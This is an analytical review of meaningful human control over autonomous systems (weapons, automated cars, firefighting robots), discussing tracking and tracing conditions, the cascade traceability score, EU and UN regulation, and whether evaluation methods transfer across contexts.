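# Whether meaningful human control is context-specific, and how far methods of evaluating it transfer across robots, domains and levels of autonomy

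## Meaningful human control and the question of transfer

Meaningful human control of an autonomous system is control that leaves at least one human properly responsible for what the system does. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to driving, surgery, hiring and rescue work. Anyone who requires such control needs a way to check whether a system meets the requirement. The few existing methods were mostly developed for one kind of machine, and it is unclear how well they work on others.

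Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, raise the question of transfer about their own method. Their robot explores burning buildings and puts out fires while a human operator supervises it. When the robot recognises a morally sensitive situation, where a decision can affect someone's welfare, rights or values, it leaves the decision to the operator. It makes all other decisions itself, and the operator can overrule this division at any time. Verhagen and colleagues call this arrangement dynamic task allocation. To evaluate it, they propose simulated missions in which evaluators score how far the robot's behaviour traces back to the operator, pause the simulation to ask what is happening, count the operator's interventions and hold an interview at the end.

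Verhagen and colleagues call it "questionable" how this method would translate to different contexts and systems. They don't necessarily see this as a fault, because what meaningful human control requires is itself specific to the context and the system. They are more hopeful about parts of the method, which they believe others can use in contexts and systems "with similar levels of autonomy and outcomes". For example, evaluators could use a driving simulation to measure a driver's ability to understand an automated car through situation awareness (perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next) and the ability to interact with it through task performance. They could even use the hit rate, the share of situations needing intervention in which the human intervened, and the true discovery rate, the share of interventions that were needed, provided the simulated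 car makes mistakes that require the driver to step in. Verhagen and colleagues expect interviews after the simulation to work in all contexts and systems, as a robust way to find the reasons behind what people did.

These are expectations based on a discussion among five experts. Verhagen and colleagues had not yet tried the method on the firefighting robot, and they list its use elsewhere, especially at higher autonomy, as future work. They also do not define "similar" in the key phrase, and "outcomes" could mean what is at stake (injury, death) or the kinds of operator response that the method counts.

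### From weapons to cars and rescue robots

Autonomous weapons, once launched, select and engage targets without human intervention. Critics objected that such machines could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, that it is wrong in principle to give a machine power over life and death, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes how the legal and political debate reduced these objections to one principle, that people must stay in control of lethal decisions and answer for them. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond such control (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*).

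The word "meaningful" is a response to a weaker requirement, common in automated warfare, that an operator be somewhere "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists critics' objections to that requirement: the operator knows only what the system provides, has little time, and tends to accept whatever the system proposes. An operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on does cause the strike, but it would be odd to say that they control it.

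Diplomats are still arguing over what kind of human control to require. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, in The Straits Times, reports that the text discussed in Geneva in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That wording leaves open which contextual factors should determine the amount and timing of control, a question recorded in Reaching Critical Will's bulletin on the talks, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The expert group's final report in September affirmed that international law requires human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that it no longer refers to predictability or traceability. In November the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate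 to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Tracking, tracing and responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought policy-makers had a principle, meaningful human control, but no theory of it, so they took one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when the process leading to it responds to reasons and is also their own. A man with agoraphobia may see that somebody in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, because the process that keeps him indoors does not respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which humans act, and so arrive at two necessary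 conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans. The test is counterfactual and modelled on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match, and if the morally relevant facts had been different, it would have registered that too. In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record in one environment therefore does not establish tracking.

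The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one human who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. This person can be an operator, a designer or a commander, and may have had that understanding well before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for it, because the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

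Where tracing fails, a responsibility gap can open, in which the system does harm and no human is properly responsible for it. In a hypothetical case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, which they see as the commanders' job. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. No single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. A similar gap could open if a firefighting robot decided on its own, and wrongly, to protect the firefighters instead of a victim.

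A related failure is easy to miss because there is someone to blame for it. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that suddenly hands full control to the driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to act and becomes the scapegoat for a faulty design. An evaluation that checked only who was formally responsible would pass this car.

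Meaningful human control is also different from good conduct. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage satisfies both conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon does what she wants and she understands what she is doing. Her attack is under meaningful human control even though it is a crime. This case is a problem for any method that infers control from good outcomes.

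### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn directly into a design. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), written by a group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, derives four more practical properties from them, using an automated car and hiring software as cases. Verhagen and colleagues later restated the properties for robots. The table gives a simple example of each property.

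| Property | Partly automated car | Firefighting robot |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral operational design domain: the situations in which the system can and ought to operate | The car steers on motorways and leaves streets full of cyclists to the driver. | The robot searches and extinguishes, and leaves choices between lives to the operator. |
| Compatible representations: human and machine have matching models of the task, the context and each other | The driver never believes that the car is steering when it is not. | The operator knows which situations the robot treats as morally harmless. |
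| Ability and authority that let humans act on their responsibility | The car gives its warning early enough for the driver to take the wheel. | The operator can overrule the robot and has time to read its messages. |
| Explicit links between the system's actions and humans aware of their moral responsibility | A log connects a swerve to decisions by the driver and the maker, who know that they answer for them. | The operator who orders an evacuation knows that she answers for it, and the robot records the order. |

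The row on ability and authority contains an ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems. Ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. The driver on the motorway does not meet the first condition, having full authority but, for those few seconds, almost no ability.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each property is a matter of degree. They expect the properties to apply to diverse systems, though the metrics for them remain "context- and system-specific".

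### In, on and off the loop

How much a human can influence a system depends on their role while it runs. Verhagen and colleagues use a common distinction between three roles. A human in the loop approves every action, like the firefighter who steers today's robots by remote control. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene. A human off the loop is not involved during operation, so the robot explores the building and makes the moral decisions itself. Dynamic task allocation puts the operator on the loop.

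None of these positions settles whether control is meaningful. The reflexive button-pusher is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that a weapon can stay under sufficient control with no operator at the moment of attack, provided that commanders followed a proper targeting procedure beforehand. They accept that control does not require closeness in space or time, but doubt that commanders at present understand such weapons well enough for the procedure to ensure control. Van Diggelen and colleagues are stricter about the division of labour. They want humans to make all moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision that humans made in advance, as a guided torpedo does.

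For cars, the engineering society SAE International defines a separate scale in its standard J3016. It runs from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5, at which the car can drive itself everywhere. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver takes over on request. At Level 4 the car no longer needs the driver to take over within those conditions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems on sale are at Level 2. Its driving simulator study is modelled on the firefighting method.

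A Level 2 driver and the firefighting operator are both on the loop, so the two systems could roughly count as having "similar levels of autonomy", but the human's task differs. The robot sorts situations by moral sensitivity and passes some to the operator, who has to catch the ones it sorted wrongly. A Level 2 driver has to watch everything because the car does no such sorting. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against measuring autonomy on a single ordered scale, because it ignores context and differences of function.

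### Four things that may or may not transfer

A measure transfers if people can use it in a new setting and it still measures the same thing there. It has at least four parts: the conditions the system has to meet, the procedure for collecting data, the content of that procedure (which questions, which events), and the interpretation of the score, especially what score counts as enough. Some of these parts can transfer to a new setting when others do not, and much of the difficulty in judging transfer comes from treating the measure as a single object.

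A silent failure is an error that comes without any warning to the human. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, the automation fails to detect a motorcyclist during an overtaking manoeuvre and steers towards a collision unless the driver corrects it. Suppose the firefighting robot finds a victim on a floor filling with smoke, wrongly classifies the situation as morally harmless, and keeps looking for the source of the fire. The operator has to notice the error and take the decision back. Suppose also that evaluators stage ten such errors in each simulator, and that the driver and the operator each catch eight.

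The conditions for meaningful human control apply almost unchanged across contexts. Someone must be able to notice an error, have the power to correct it, and know that they are responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended their account for autonomous systems in general and applied it to cars, although whose reasons count, and which of those reasons, varies from case to case.

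The procedure also transfers, because the calculation does not depend on fires or roads. Evaluators stage errors, record who intervened, and divide the number of hits by the total number of hits and misses. With 8 hits and 2 misses, the hit rate is 80% in both simulators.

The content is harder to transfer because the staged errors differ in kind. The robot misjudged what was morally at stake, so an operator who steps in has probably recognised that the robot should not be making a decision about a person's life. The car failed to detect a motorcycle, and a driver who steers away has seen it. She may have thought about her responsibility or may just have good reflexes, but her intervention is counted the same either way. Two evaluators could therefore follow identical steps and end up measuring moral awareness with the robot and reaction with the car. The questions about the situation would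 also need rewriting. Operators would be asked where the victim is and who is deciding about her, while drivers would be asked where the motorcyclist is and whether the car has detected him.

Scores are also hard to interpret across domains. A miss in the driving scenario is a collision, whereas a miss in the fire scenario means that the robot made a decision that belonged to the operator, though it may by luck have chosen what the operator would have chosen. There is little reason to expect 80% to be an equally good or bad result in both. A low score can also have different causes. Verhagen and colleagues distinguish an operator overloaded with information, for whom the robot should change, from an inexperienced one, who needs training. George and colleagues add that drivers can lose vigilance when they have too little to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that judging how much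 of a property is sufficient in a given context requires "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis", which no score from another domain can replace.

Under this division, most of the claims that Verhagen and colleagues made in 2024 concern procedure. Evaluators can pause a simulation, count drivers' interventions and interview the drivers afterwards. The proviso that the car must make mistakes concerns content, but it does not specify what kind of mistake. Verhagen and colleagues make no claim about how to compare a driver's score with an operator's. Their boldest expectation, that interviews will work everywhere, is safest as a claim about the format. An evaluator can always ask people why they did not step in, but still has to work out what to ask a driver and what the answers imply about control.

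## The argument that control depends on context and system

Verhagen and colleagues are not alone in thinking that meaningful human control depends on the context and the system. The experts in their focus group also brought up context, and the same view appears in philosophy, engineering and law. The reasons for it come from several works. Put together, they make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

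1. A system is under meaningful human control only if it tracks the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and someone has the understanding that tracing requires.
2. The relevant moral reasons differ from one situation to another.
3. The relevant humans differ too.
4. The time people have, the harm at stake and the abilities of the system differ, which changes how reliably the system must respond and what a human must know and be able to do.
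5. Therefore, what meaningful human control requires differs between contexts and systems.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent" and want designers to begin by identifying the relevant people, the relevant moral reasons and the level of responsiveness that the circumstances demand. An automated car, for example, should always obey the traffic rules and should sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road as well. To be under meaningful human control, a military robot must respond to the laws of armed conflict and a care robot to the norms between a caregiver and a patient, but a car need not respond to either.

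The car also illustrates the third premise. A driver who is late may want to break the speed limit, and a car that stops her from doing so is not following her reasons. It can still be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of the legislators who set the limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open which humans' reasons the system must follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that hiring involves at least two groups with different concerns. An employer may want more applicants or less discrimination, while applicants may want a say in how they present themselves to the software.

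The required response can differ even when the reasons and the people are the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare two service robots that deal with people in distress, one in healthcare and one in a commercial setting. Both should respond to distress, but the healthcare robot should arguably respond more. Context also affects when people should make decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, in which people make the moral decision before the problem occurs, from real-time control, in which they make it when the problem occurs or shortly before. Prior control leaves more time to think than real-time control but relies on less accurate information. The best mix depends on how fast events move and how much people can foresee. The information an operator needs can even change during a single task.

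A car that cannot safely deal with cyclists may remain under meaningful human control if road builders give it a separate lane. Designers can therefore change part of the context.

The premises seem hard to deny, but they support a weaker conclusion than "it all depends on context". The first premise is the same everywhere, but which reasons count, whose reasons they are, how much responsiveness is needed and what understanding is required all vary. Some of that variation is in degree, as with the two service robots, and some is in kind, as when the relevant reasons change from traffic rules to the care of a patient. This difference matters a great deal for measurement.

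If meaningful human control is "norm-dependent", two evaluators can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it is under such control, because they disagree about which norms it should follow. Measurement can't settle that disagreement, so evaluators have to choose the norms first.

### The moral operational design domain

If control depends on context, the context has to be specified. Car engineers already do this for technical conditions by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the automation can function, such as types of road, weather and other road users. The human driver is responsible outside that domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a moral operational design domain, which adds what the system ought to do. Their simplest example is a hammer, which can serve as a weapon but ought to be used for nails.

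Designers who want to specify such a domain start with a model of the environment. They then look for the moral reasons at stake through earlier cases, interviews and workshops with the people affected. For an automated car, these might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. The reasons can conflict, so the designers have to say openly how they dealt with the conflicts.

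They also have to keep the system inside the domain. Established techniques for enforcing physical limits include geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of a given area, and envelope protection, which prevents a pilot from steering an aircraft beyond its limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries to stay blurred, and they want humans to decide when a system should depart from them. Humans may also decide that nobody should use the system in a certain context. Checking whether a system stays within its moral domain is therefore a deliberate analysis of the system, the people and their surroundings, and "not a binary check".

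The domain also determines much of what an evaluator would have to test, such as which matching models the human and machine need. A car that meets a pedestrian may need to model only the pedestrian's position and direction of movement, or it may also need to estimate the pedestrian's age and intentions. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software need the same idea of what "competence" or "teamwork" means for the job, and that idea is open to dispute.

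The moral domain could help evaluators judge whether methods transfer between systems, though Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not develop this use. If designers described the moral domains of two systems, evaluators could compare the descriptions to find exactly which reasons, people and circumstances differ. That would be more informative than asking whether the systems have "similar levels of autonomy and outcomes". The comparison would be only as good as the descriptions, and the blurred boundaries would remain a problem.

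### What twelve experts consider relevant

In *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince, 2025), the researchers asked twelve experts a version of the question "Which features of the context matter?" Four of the experts were from human factors, four from engineering and AI, three from philosophy and one from the military. All worked in Australia or the Netherlands and had more than ten years of experience. Each interview took about two hours.

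The researchers used the repertory grid, an interview technique from personality psychology that brings out the concepts people use to tell things apart. An interviewer names three things and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, someone might answer that the cat and dog make suitable pets. The interviewer repeats this with new sets of three until the person runs out of new concepts. The person then rates every item on every concept from 1 to 5.

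The researchers asked the experts to compare eight systems "from a perspective of control". The systems included an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a munition that circles until it detects a particular radar, a small drone that recognises a person by their face and kills them, and a software agent that spreads propaganda on social media.

The experts produced 156 concepts. The researchers grouped 111 of these by hand into 17 common ones, each mentioned at least twice. Another 26 each came from only one expert, and the researchers set the rest aside as unclear. The table shows some of the common concepts. Disagreement is the average standard deviation of the ratings, so a higher number means the experts placed the same systems further apart on the five-point scale.

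| Concept | From | To | Times mentioned | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | low | high | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | no physical effects | physical effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | continuous | set and forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Situation awareness required of the human | high | low | 6 | 1.1 |
| Moral sensitivity | insensitive | sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | part of the team | not part of it | 3 | 2.1 |

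Some experts raised the same concept more than once in different words, which is why autonomy has more mentions than there were experts. No concept came up in all twelve interviews. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided the number of concepts each pair of experts shared by the number of different concepts the pair used. The average was 0.18 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). Two experts with ten concepts each would score about 0.18 if they shared three. No comparable study exists to show whether this is unusually low.

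These results are weak evidence that control depends on context. The researchers chose eight very different systems and asked how they differed, so a long list of differences was to be expected. When two experts rate the same drone differently, they are disagreeing about the same context. That is a separate problem from context-dependence, and perhaps a worse one for an evaluator. A robot that assigns decisions by moral sensitivity depends on some agreement about what is morally sensitive, and the four ratings of that concept were among the more scattered in the study.

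The experts' comments after the rating are more relevant. They had also judged how morally permissible each system was, and several said they needed more context to judge well, such as how developers had tested an algorithm and the exact conditions in which people would use it. They also disagreed about robots that work like teammates. Some considered these robots more permissible because humans stay closely involved, while others worried that they accept very broad instructions. However, these judgments were about permissibility, which is a separate question from control.

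### Context in the EU AI Act

Legislators have adopted the idea too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers either build these measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

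The article does, however, list what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The list is the same for hiring software as for a system that assesses creditworthiness, but how much of each ability is enough depends on the case.

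The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

Article 14 is a useful model of how a law can make the amount of oversight depend on context while keeping the list of overseers' abilities fixed. It does not directly govern the weapons or most of the cars in this debate, because the Act excludes purely military systems and largely leaves motor vehicles to their own legislation.

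### Context in the UN weapons talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have relied more heavily on the word "context". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a draft of November 2024 that would have prohibited using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations in 2025 whether the phrase allowed indirect control, such as control exercised before the system selects a target on its own. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegations were still debating the term that September.

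For the 2026 talks, in den Bosch also moved the phrase from the section on existing humanitarian law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons (his explanation is in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). It opened its own paragraph in the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text*, 2025). ThePrint reports that its purpose was to ensure that systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention comply with humanitarian law. By August 2026 the draft contained four specific measures on human judgement and control, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) described as practical operational guidance.

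The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report specifies how people exercise the control and judgment that it requires. He did not use the term "context-appropriate" in his summary, but he referred to context when he mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons "in different circumstances".

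At the same session, Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Austria asked for legal clarity and warned against having many national interpretations. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

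The review conference in November did not resolve this. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but any one country could block them because decisions under the convention require consensus. Experts instead received a two-year mandate under which they may recommend what legal form an instrument should take, and Anews notes that a binding protocol is one option. The ICRC pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The specification of control in the September report is not binding on anyone until states adopt such an instrument.

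### Is the requirement too vague to enforce?

Russia's position illustrates an old complaint that if the right amount of control depends on the circumstances, and each state or company judges its own circumstances, almost any amount can be called sufficient. Van Diggelen and colleagues partly agree. They write that because human involvement depends so heavily on context, a ban on weapons without meaningful human control is open to several interpretations, and a badly defined ban could put irresponsible restrictions on the states that obey it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite critics who find meaningful human control ill-defined and others who fault the concept for ignoring the operational context.

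The usual reply is that many legal standards depend on circumstances. Drivers have to take reasonable care, and what is reasonable differs between a motorway and a school street. Courts can still enforce this duty because they know which factors to consider and have earlier cases to compare. The reply works better for Article 14, which names the factors and the abilities, than for the bare phrase "context-appropriate", which names neither. A standard seems to be vague less because it depends on context than because it leaves out the factors or who decides.

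In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a limit on how loosely states may interpret meaningful human control. She imagines three states that all endorse the principle. The first requires informed human approval of every action, the second requires an operator who can veto actions, and the third treats the original programming as sufficient. Crootof sees advantages in this flexibility, because it helps states agree on a standard for a new technology. But she argues that no interpretation may undermine the existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take feasible precautions. The third state therefore could not use its programming as a defence if the weapon was unable to tell a civilian from a soldier. By the same logic, a state could not insist on human approval where this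 would foreseeably make attacks more harmful to civilians.

Someone who argues that control depends on context can accept this minimum, since requirements can still vary above it. The UN draft of December 2025 included both a paragraph on context-appropriate control and prohibitions that applied in every context, such as a ban on attacking civilians.

Crootof's floor has limits, though. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe soldiers in Afghanistan under fire from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers could destroy the building, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Distinction and proportionality apply, but offer little guidance on which to choose. The floor also concerns the lawfulness of attacks. A weapon could fail the tracing condition, because no one understood it well enough to be responsible for it, and still happen to hit only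 lawful targets.

Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, want a minimum standard for control itself. They argue that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. This rule is clear and easy to check, but someone who pushes the button by reflex would satisfy it, and well-prepared control exercised in advance would not.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini accept that different weapons and uses need different levels of control, but they do not trust states to pick the level. They argue that, whatever the weapon, humans must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, someone must be legally answerable, and decisions about people's lives must stay with moral agents, which machines are not. Since nobody can fully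 predict how autonomous weapons will behave, they would apply the strictest levels of control by default. They would allow exceptions only if states agree internationally that less control would still preserve all three human roles. A plausible exception is a system that defends against incoming missiles, where an operator would have only seconds to veto an interception.

This proposal answers the complaint about vagueness better than a floor does, because a state that wants less control has to argue for it. Its main drawback is that it may block a safer system until enough states agree. Once the default was in force, a deadlock among states would leave it in place, but they would first have to adopt it, and the November conference suggests how hard that would be. One default also cannot serve every domain. Requiring human approval of each steering movement would defeat the purpose of a partly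 automated car, and requiring approval of each action would restore the workload that the firefighting robot was supposed to reduce for its operator.

### From varying requirements to varying measures

Even if the requirements for control differ between contexts, a method for measuring control in one context will not necessarily fail in another. Verhagen and colleagues, however, treat the context-dependence of control as a reason why their method may not transfer.

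Even if systems need different levels of control, it does not follow that they need different methods of measuring it. The right temperature is about 5 degrees in a refrigerator, 20 in a living room and perhaps 80 in a sauna, but the same kind of thermometer works in all of them. Similarly, an operator of one system may need to notice nearly every error while an operator of another need not, but this alone is no reason to count errors differently.

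Context also changes within a single domain, and even within a single mission. Whether there is a family in the building changes what the soldiers should do, and one fire may involve trapped victims while the next involves none. If every difference in requirements invalidated the measure, as this step assumes, the firefighting method could not transfer even from one burning building to another.

The inference is valid only with the added premise that when the context changes, what is being measured changes too, so that the old procedure no longer captures what matters. For example, someone who uses a thermometer to judge comfort will do well in similar rooms but badly when one room is dry and another very humid. The thermometer still measures temperature correctly in both, but temperature has become a poorer guide to comfort.

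No instrument measures responsibility directly, so evaluators of meaningful human control count interventions or test an operator's awareness and take the result as a sign of control. Whether a measure that indicates control in one setting also does so in another depends on what changes between them.

Evaluators could stage the same signs of distress for both service robots and count how often each responds. They would only have to set a higher pass mark for the healthcare robot. The requirement varies in degree here, so the extra premise is false and the measure transfers.

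A care robot and a car need to respond to different kinds of reasons. A test of how the robot responds to distress would reveal little about whether the car follows traffic rules. The content of the test therefore does not transfer from one to the other, though the general procedure still could.

A method of evaluating control can transfer even less well when the relevant humans change. For example, commanders might plan an attack in detail and the weapon might then carry it out with no operator involved. If this counts as control at all, it depends on what the commanders understood beforehand. Even a perfect test of the awareness of someone watching the weapon in flight would not measure that understanding.

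*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* compares military AI systems with five different functions, from generating targets to cyber operations, on six indicators that it interprets "category-specifically". This may well be the sensible way to compare such different systems. But if an indicator of human control measures one thing in missile defence and another in a cyber operation, two systems with the same score may not be under the same degree of human control.

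The failure of the inference does not show that measures transfer, so each measure needs its own evidence. Evaluators could, for instance, change something in the new setting that should affect control, such as the time an operator has or the information on the screen, and see whether the score changes. If operators with two seconds to react score as well as those with twenty, in a task that plainly requires thought, the measure is probably picking up something other than control.

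## Scoring traceability, from automated cars to firefighting robots

One measure of meaningful human control has already moved from one domain to another, at least in theory. Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed the cascade method to score how well an automated car meets the tracing condition, and Verhagen and colleagues adapted it for their firefighting robot. They trace the method to *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), which breaks automated driving down into vehicle and driver components so that evaluators can follow the chain of control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the scoring.

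The method splits traceability into four aspects, which evaluators rate from 0 to 5:

1. Operational control: how far a human or the machine is actually operating the system.
2. Involvement: how far a human takes part.
3. Understanding and interaction: how well that human understands the system and can use it.
4. Moral responsibility: how well that human understands their own responsibility for the system.

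Only the last two are part of the tracing condition. The others check its preconditions, since human control requires that something operates the vehicle and that a human is involved.

The method then turns the ratings into "critical scores", each of which limits the next. In the version for the firefighting robot, the rule is:

- c1 = max(human control, robot control)
- c2 = min(c1, involvement)
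- c3 = min(c2, understanding, ability to interact)
- c4 = min(c3, grasp of moral responsibility)

The final traceability score is c4, the last of four critical scores. Suppose the robot's control rates 4, the operator's control 2, her involvement 3, her understanding 5, her ability to interact 4 and her grasp of moral responsibility 5. The critical scores are then 4, 3, 3 and 3, so the final score is 3, because her high rating for understanding cannot make up for her lower rating for involvement.

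Because every step after the first takes a minimum, c4 is the lowest of c1 and the other four ratings. The order of the steps doesn't affect the final score, only the intermediate critical scores, which show where the score first dropped. A minimum suits the tracing condition better than an average because someone who understands the robot perfectly but has no idea that she is responsible for it doesn't partly satisfy the condition.

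Because the first step takes the maximum, a machine that does nearly everything itself gets a high c1. This is a problem only if someone reads c1 as a sign of human control.

### The inattentive driver

According to Verhagen and colleagues, the cascade's developers applied it to an inattentive driver who struggles to take back control of an automated car. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three real accidents, including one that shows the difficulty such a driver faces. In Arizona in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its system was operating normally. The car detected her six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that braking was necessary, but its emergency braking was off and it had no function to alert the driver. The driver was distracted and reacted less than a second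 before the impact.

Operational control would score high because the car was steering and controlling its speed. Involvement would also score fairly well, at least nominally, because a driver was at the wheel to watch the road. The score would drop at the third step. Calvert and colleagues cite strong evidence that people who only monitor a machine lose awareness of the situation and react slowly. They therefore doubt that the drivers in the three crashes could properly judge what the car would do or how quickly they themselves could react. The drivers should have known that others might hold them responsible, so the fourth rating could be high on its own, but c4 cannot exceed c3.

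Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores for a car that either a human or the automation can drive. It scored 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement and 2 for each of the other two aspects, so its final score was 2 out of 5. Someone who assessed only operational control would have found no problem.

The rule for cars also differs from the firefighting version in that several people, including designers, can be rated, and each aspect gets the highest rating that any of them reaches. The stated reason is that one person's perfect performance on an aspect may already guarantee control. However, this rule can hide the gap that the method is meant to find. In the three crashes, Calvert and colleagues concluded that the drivers could grasp their responsibility but not the limits of the car. The designers knew those limits, but their companies mostly used disclaimers to shield themselves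 from blame. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Aspect | Driver | Designer | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and interaction | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Grasp of moral responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If operational control and involvement also score 5, the car gets a perfect 5, even though nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Evaluators could avoid this by running the whole cascade for each person and taking the best final score, which here is 1. The problem did not arise in the published case, because nobody scored above 2 on either aspect.

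The firefighting version avoids it by scoring only the operator, but this leaves out a designer who understands the robot and accepts responsibility for it, and who could satisfy the tracing condition even if the operator did not. Evaluators therefore check whether the car's behaviour traces back to anyone, but whether the robot's traces back to the operator specifically.

### What five experts thought

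Before adapting the cascade, Verhagen and colleagues discussed it with five experts in an online focus group lasting about 90 minutes. Two were computer scientists, and the others came from engineering, law and human factors. All had published on meaningful human control, and four had published on ways to measure it.

The researchers presented six deliberately provocative statements. Three were about tracing: that only subjective measures can capture it, that the cascade covers all of its aspects, and that a threshold for the final score would be a good idea. The other three were about an operator who fails to correct the robot: that such misses show a lack of meaningful human control if the operator did not notice that the situation was morally sensitive, that they do not show this if the operator noticed but was overloaded, and that the hit rate matters for control but the true discovery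 rate does not.

The researchers analysed the transcript with reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels relevant passages and groups the labels into themes. The method relies on the researcher's interpretation and does not aim for agreement between several coders. One person coded the transcript and arrived at six themes.

Most of the experts found the cascade valuable but imperfect, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. All five rejected the threshold because they considered the ratings too subjective for any score to show that tracing was sufficient. They wanted designers to aim for the highest possible score instead. One objected that a threshold "is a way of automating the decision".

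This advice works for a designer choosing between two versions of a robot. It is less useful to a fire department deciding whether to use the robot at all, because even the best available version might score 1. Another expert suggested treating the score as an indication and letting a human judge whether the robot meets the condition. That seems sensible, but the decisive judgment then takes place outside the method.

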